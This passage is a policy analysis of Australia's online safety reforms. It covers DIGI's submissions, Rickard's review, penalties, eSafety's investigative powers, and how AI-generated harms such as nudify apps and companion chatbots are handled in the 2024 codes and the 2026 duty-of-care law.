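Rickard's issues paper had said that Australia's penalties were far below those in Ireland, the European Union and the United Kingdom. DIGI replied in Recommendation O that any new powers or penalties should follow a thorough evaluation of the existing ones and fix weaknesses it had found. DIGI considered the comparisons unhelpful because the foreign laws were new, covered fewer services and took a different approach. It also said that eSafety had powers foreign regulators lacked, such as the power to have an app removed from app stores or to ask a court to shut down a social media service.

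The claim about foreign regulators was at best exaggerated, since Britain's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, lets the regulator ask a court to make app stores and internet providers cut off access to a service. The argument for evaluation was better. When DIGI wrote, several codes and standards were still unfinished and eSafety had not begun using periodic reporting notices, so nobody could yet say how well the whole system worked.

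But it doesn't take years of data to judge whether the maximum penalty was large enough. A company with annual revenue of A$100 billion takes in the maximum of A$782,500 about every four minutes, so the fine will rarely exceed what such a company would save by ignoring the rule. Rickard's review, which covered penalties and powers, was also an evaluation of a sort.

| Stage | Highest penalty for a company |
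|---|---|
| The Act in 2024 | A$782,500 |
| Rickard's proposal, October 2024 | A$50 million or 5% of global annual turnover, whichever is greater |
| The bill as introduced, October 2026 | A$109.2 million |
| The law as passed, November 2026 | 5% of global revenue, perhaps with A$109 million as an alternative |

Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms* (2026) gives the A$109.2 million figure for the bill as introduced. Lander & Rogers' *Australia's digital duty of care reforms* (2026) had earlier given a lower figure, more than A$21.84 million, for some penalties in the September draft. The government may not have raised the penalty between the draft and the bill, because A$109.2 million is exactly five times A$21.84 million, and Australian courts can generally fine a company five times the amount that applies to an individual.

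The Greens then secured amendments that increased the maximum further. McGuirk (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*, reported that it rose from A$109 million to 5 per cent of global revenue, while Information Age gave the new maximum as A$109 million "or up to 5 per cent". The difference between these accounts matters mainly to smaller companies, because 5 per cent of the largest platforms' revenue is far more than A$109 million. If the law applies whichever sum is greater, as Rickard proposed, the fixed amount is the maximum for any company with global revenue below about A$2.2 billion.

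These are maximums, and Rickard thought going to court should normally be a last resort. eSafety would first try persuasion, directions to fix a problem, or binding promises from the company. In her experience, most large foreign companies obeyed Australian law once a regulator took action. That supports DIGI's view that the existing system worked better than one would expect from its low penalties. But companies that cooperate over small fines may resist a duty that requires expensive changes to their products.

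### Investigative powers

Rickard recommended many new investigative powers for eSafety, including powers to investigate whether a company was meeting its duty of care, order it to pay for an audit, and use "sock puppet" accounts, which pose as ordinary users, to see what a service shows people. Companies would have to keep records of how they complied. She also wanted companies to collect a phone number from everyone who opened an account, and not to tell users when eSafety had asked for their details.

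The last two proposals affect users at least as much as companies, and would make it harder to speak anonymously online. The Australian Government supported the audits and record-keeping. It supported most of the other powers only in principle, and promised to consider whether they were proportionate and how they would affect users' rights. It rejected a licensing scheme for major services. It also rejected a requirement that major platforms have a local presence, which it thought might breach trade agreements. It left open whether eSafety should be able to block services or disrupt their business after serious breaches.

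The 2026 bill included new compliance and investigative powers and provisions on sock puppet identities, which the Senate committee dealt with under research and data access. The Australian Government's September draft also made existing powers faster to use. eSafety could order a service to remove bullying or abuse 24 hours after a complaint instead of 48. If someone reposted the material within six months of an earlier notice, the victim would not need to complain to the service again. These changes fit Recommendation O quite well, because they fix specific weaknesses that Rickard had found in the existing schemes.

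A separate bill on the ban on social media accounts for under-16s is harder to reconcile with DIGI's advice. *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority* (So, 2026) reports that by August 2026 a Senate committee had backed wider authority for eSafety and higher penalties for major platforms. The bill would double the fines for breaking the ban, and a critic quoted in the Institute of Public Affairs' *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026) said it would allow "regulatory fishing expeditions". The ban took effect only in December 2025, so there has been little time to learn whether the original fines were too low.

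## How did DIGI want AI-generated harm to be regulated?

DIGI wanted the Act to treat harm from AI like any other harm. In Recommendation E it asked for requirements that were technologically neutral "as far as reasonably practicable". For example, a service would have to reduce the risk of child abuse images whether they came from a camera or an image generator. But by July 2024 eSafety and the government had already written several rules specifically for AI, and more followed.

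### The AI rules of 2024

Most of these rules covered generative AI, which produces new text, images or video on request. One covered recommender systems, which determine what each user sees.

| Rule | Services covered | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine code | Search engines with AI features | Reduce the risk that those features produce child sexual abuse material and similar Class 1 material |
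| Standard for designated internet services, "high impact generative AI" category | Apps and websites that people could use to generate the most heavily restricted kinds of material | Test AI models for this risk and change them to reduce it |
| The same standard, model platform category | Websites that distribute AI models | Prohibit the use of models to make Class 1 material, and act on breaches |
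| Expectation 8A | Social media, messaging and designated internet services that use generative AI | Build in safety measures and take reasonable steps to minimise unlawful or harmful output |
| Expectation 8B | The same kinds of service, if they use recommender systems | Build in safety measures and take reasonable steps to avoid amplifying unlawful or harmful material |

Industry's draft of the search engine code, which DIGI had helped to write, did not cover AI-generated material. In early 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and Google announced similar plans. eSafety decided that the draft was out of date and asked for a new one. The new code took effect in March 2024, and the standard took effect that December.

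### DIGI's case for neutrality

DIGI argued that detailed rules for new technologies were unsustainable because the technologies change so quickly. The search engine code partly supports this, since its first draft was obsolete within months. But the draft became obsolete because its drafters had assumed that search engines find material rather than create it, so even a rule that does not mention AI can depend on how older technology worked.

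DIGI also said that people use these services for many purposes, and that the government accepted that many uses of AI needed no regulation. This is a good argument against a single rule for all AI, but a weaker one against the standard, because its strictest AI requirements applied only to services that people could use to make heavily restricted material. Those requirements would have had little effect on a company whose software summarises invoices, for example.

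DIGI also argued that AI can make services safer. Microsoft was adding GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, to its moderation of the Microsoft Start service to block content that broke its policies. DIGI did not want regulation to discourage this use of AI. However, none of the rules in the table stopped companies from using AI to moderate content.

DIGI had given a better example four months earlier. The government had suggested that, to meet Expectation 8A, companies could make sure the training material for generative AI contained nothing unlawful or harmful. DIGI replied that some companies use AI models internally to find harmful content. Such a model may have to learn from examples of that content, so a measure meant for public chatbots and image generators could have weakened a safety tool. The measure was only a suggestion, but neutral rules make this kind of mistake less likely.

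### From February to July

In a submission of 26 February on the proposed changes to the Expectations, DIGI (2024) asked the government to defer 8A and 8B until Rickard had finished her review, but the government added both. DIGI said that the existing Expectations already covered AI, and quoted eSafety's guidance that they applied to harmful material "irrespective of how it is generated". It also noted that the industry department was working on a voluntary AI safety standard and on labels for AI-generated material. DIGI argued that new rules would constrain Rickard's thinking, including on whether the Act should stay technology-neutral.

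In July DIGI asked Rickard to keep the Act neutral. This was consistent with its request in February, when it said that it preferred neutrality and wanted the review to settle the matter. Both requests had the practical effect of avoiding rules written for AI. DIGI had argued that the review was the right place to consider AI, but it gave the subject three short paragraphs in its submission and proposed no new protection against AI-generated harm.

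DIGI's claim in the February submission that 8A largely duplicated existing expectations is harder to reconcile with its claim that 8A would be a "considerable departure" from existing policy. If 8A added almost nothing, it was unlikely to do much damage. DIGI could answer that the departure was singling out a technology, and that duplicate provisions still create work if eSafety asks about each one separately.

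DIGI was also less neutral about encryption, because it wanted eSafety to make allowances for the technical limits of encrypted services. It presented this as a general principle about technical capability, which is compatible with neutrality. But a general principle about risk could also be neutral and still require more of services that use generative AI.

### When does a search engine become something else?

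DIGI asked whether a search engine that adds generative AI becomes a designated internet service, the Act's catch-all category. It noted that the Act did not define search engines, and that the definition of a designated internet service excluded only some of the other categories. A service could therefore seem to belong to more than one category.

How a search engine and its chatbot were classified affected which rules the company had to follow. The Expectations did not apply to search engines, so section 8A would cover the chatbot only if it was a designated internet service itself or made the search engine one. In either case, the standard's rules on high-impact AI might also apply.

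A search engine that puts a short AI summary above its links is still mainly helping people find web pages, and the search code dealt with such AI features. But the company might also let people generate pictures and hold long conversations that never lead to another website. At a separate address, the same chatbot would probably be a designated internet service. The Australian Government's May 2026 issues paper put many generative AI services, including chatbots and image generators, in that category. It is hard to see why a chatbot should face different rules because it shares a page with a search box.

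Rickard dealt with this by looking at what a service does, so she would have treated search engines that generate content as online platforms. Like DIGI, she wanted the law to stay technology-neutral, but she listed generative AI among the features that make a service riskier. This is a sensible compromise because a company that adds an image generator would have to think about how people might misuse it, but the law would not require a particular safeguard that may soon be useless.

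### What can a neutral law miss?

The Act already dealt quite well with people who post deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. Its scheme for intimate images covers altered images as well as genuine ones, so it applies whether or not someone used AI. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered a man to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfake sexual images of Australian women. DIGI's approach works here because the harm to the victim is much the same whatever software the culprit used.

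"Nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, are harder to regulate. eSafety can order a website to remove an image, but that does not stop the app from producing another. A teenager may also make images of his classmates and show them to others on his phone without posting them anywhere. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, tried to close a similar gap in the criminal law with the *Criminal Code Amendment (Using Technology to Generate Child Abuse Material) Bill 2025*, which proposed new offences for people who create, train or use tools that help produce child abuse material.

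A neutral law could also cover these tools. Parliament could prohibit any product designed mainly to make sexual images of people without their consent, including products that use methods not yet invented. The weakness of the older schemes was that they dealt with material only after somebody had posted it. DIGI's principle of focusing on harms would allow a rule about tools, although DIGI did not suggest one.

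The AI-specific rules were useful in the meantime. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a company whose nudify sites people had used to make sexual images of Australian schoolchildren, and in November it announced that the company had withdrawn the sites from Australia. eSafety might have achieved this under a general duty, but a category written for generative AI made it harder for the company to argue that the rules did not apply.

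Companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners, expose a different weakness. A rule against encouraging suicide can apply equally to a person and a machine. But if a chatbot tells a lonely 13-year-old every night that it missed her, she may gradually stop seeing her friends, even though no single message is harmful. A regulator with power only over harmful material would have nothing to remove. A duty that covers design is better suited to this problem, but the regulator would still have to show that the law recognises emotional dependence on a chatbot as a harm.

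### Chatbots in the codes and the 2026 law

DIGI was one of the industry associations that drafted the Class 2 codes. In June 2025 eSafety asked industry for stronger commitments on AI companions, and in September it registered codes that included them. Since March 2026, companies have had to prevent these chatbots from having sexual conversations with children or encouraging children to harm themselves. DIGI helped to write these rules for a particular technology a year after advising against such rules, though its choice was constrained because eSafety could have rejected the drafts and written a standard instead. The measures are still mostly about types of content, and do not address children becoming dependent on the chatbots.

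In October 2026 the House of Representatives tried to fill that gap by accepting an amendment from Chaney on chatbot behaviour that "simulates emotional intimacy" and encourages a child to depend on it "in place of human relationships". Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had spoken the night before about people who regard a chatbot as their best friend. The amendment does not ban children from using chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. A friendly maths tutor should not be covered, since the amendment applies only to behaviour that both simulates intimacy and fosters dependence.

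The Australian Government's September draft already had an open-ended category for anything that could seriously harm a child, which might have been enough without the amendment. The advantage of the amendment is that eSafety would not have to prove in every case that this kind of dependence is harmful. It would still have to prove that the dependence existed and that the chatbot had encouraged it.

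### Fake nudes

The September draft also gave eSafety a new power over nudify tools. If eSafety had reasonable grounds to believe that an app or website was designed or used mainly to generate "fake nude material", it could order app stores and search engines to remove the app, links to it or advertising for it. They would have 24 hours to comply, unless eSafety allowed longer. The maximum penalty for disobeying an order was a tenth of the maximum for breaching the duty of care. The power was still in the bill when the Senate committee reported in November.

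This is close to what DIGI had asked for, because the provision doesn't mention AI. Whether it applies depends on the tool's purpose, so it would cover software with the same purpose whatever technology it used. It also puts the burden on companies that eSafety can easily reach, including DIGI's members Apple, Google and Microsoft, when the app's developer may be anonymous or abroad.

However, the main-purpose test excludes general tools. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Most people use Grok for other things, so eSafety could not have used this power against it and would have had to rely on the duty of care or other rules. Under the draft, eSafety also could not send the notices to social media services that carry advertisements for nudify apps. The part of the draft that created the power did not define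 "fake nude material", so it is unclear whether an app that draws only imaginary people would count.

The classification problem DIGI raised also affects this power. Many people now look things up by asking a chatbot. If a chatbot recommends a nudify website, eSafety can use this power to order it to stop only if the chatbot counts as a search engine.

### How neutral is the result?

The central duty is largely technology-neutral. The September draft would require a company to assess the risks of its service before making any change that could add new ones. That would cover a new chatbot or image generator, and whatever technology replaces them. The draft would repeal the codes, standards and Expectations, along with all the AI rules in the table above. eSafety could publish guidelines on AI, but they would not be binding in themselves.

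But the draft did name AI in its list of services that owed the duty, which included services that let users generate material with AI and share it through another online service. This entry may have been unnecessary, since the government already regarded many such services as designated internet services, which were also on the list. It was also narrower than that general category. A companion chatbot whose users talk to it privately might not meet the condition about sharing but could still be a designated internet service, so in this case the neutral wording gives better protection than the wording about AI.

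Neutral wording covers an AI-generated harm only if the law includes that harm. The Point reports that the bill listed deepfake nudes as seriously harmful, whereas the September draft had not named them. After a backlash, the government also removed the minister's power to add to the lists of harms. DIGI had wanted Parliament to decide which harms counted, but without that power, the law may not cover a new harm to adults until Parliament amends it. For instance, a chatbot that feeds an adult's delusions doesn't clearly fit any item on the September list unless it also encourages something like suicide or crime. Children have more protection because their list still has an open-ended category.

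The least neutral rules in the draft concerned social media feeds. Social media services would have to switch off certain features for children under 16, including recommender systems and endless scrolling. The draft treated these features as harmful by definition, so eSafety would not have to show that a particular one had harmed anyone. This went much further than Expectation 8B, which DIGI had asked the government to defer. The rules may also become outdated in the way DIGI predicted, because the draft defined a recommender feature as one that uses information associated with a person's account. A company might try to avoid the rule by basing its recommendations on the person's device instead.
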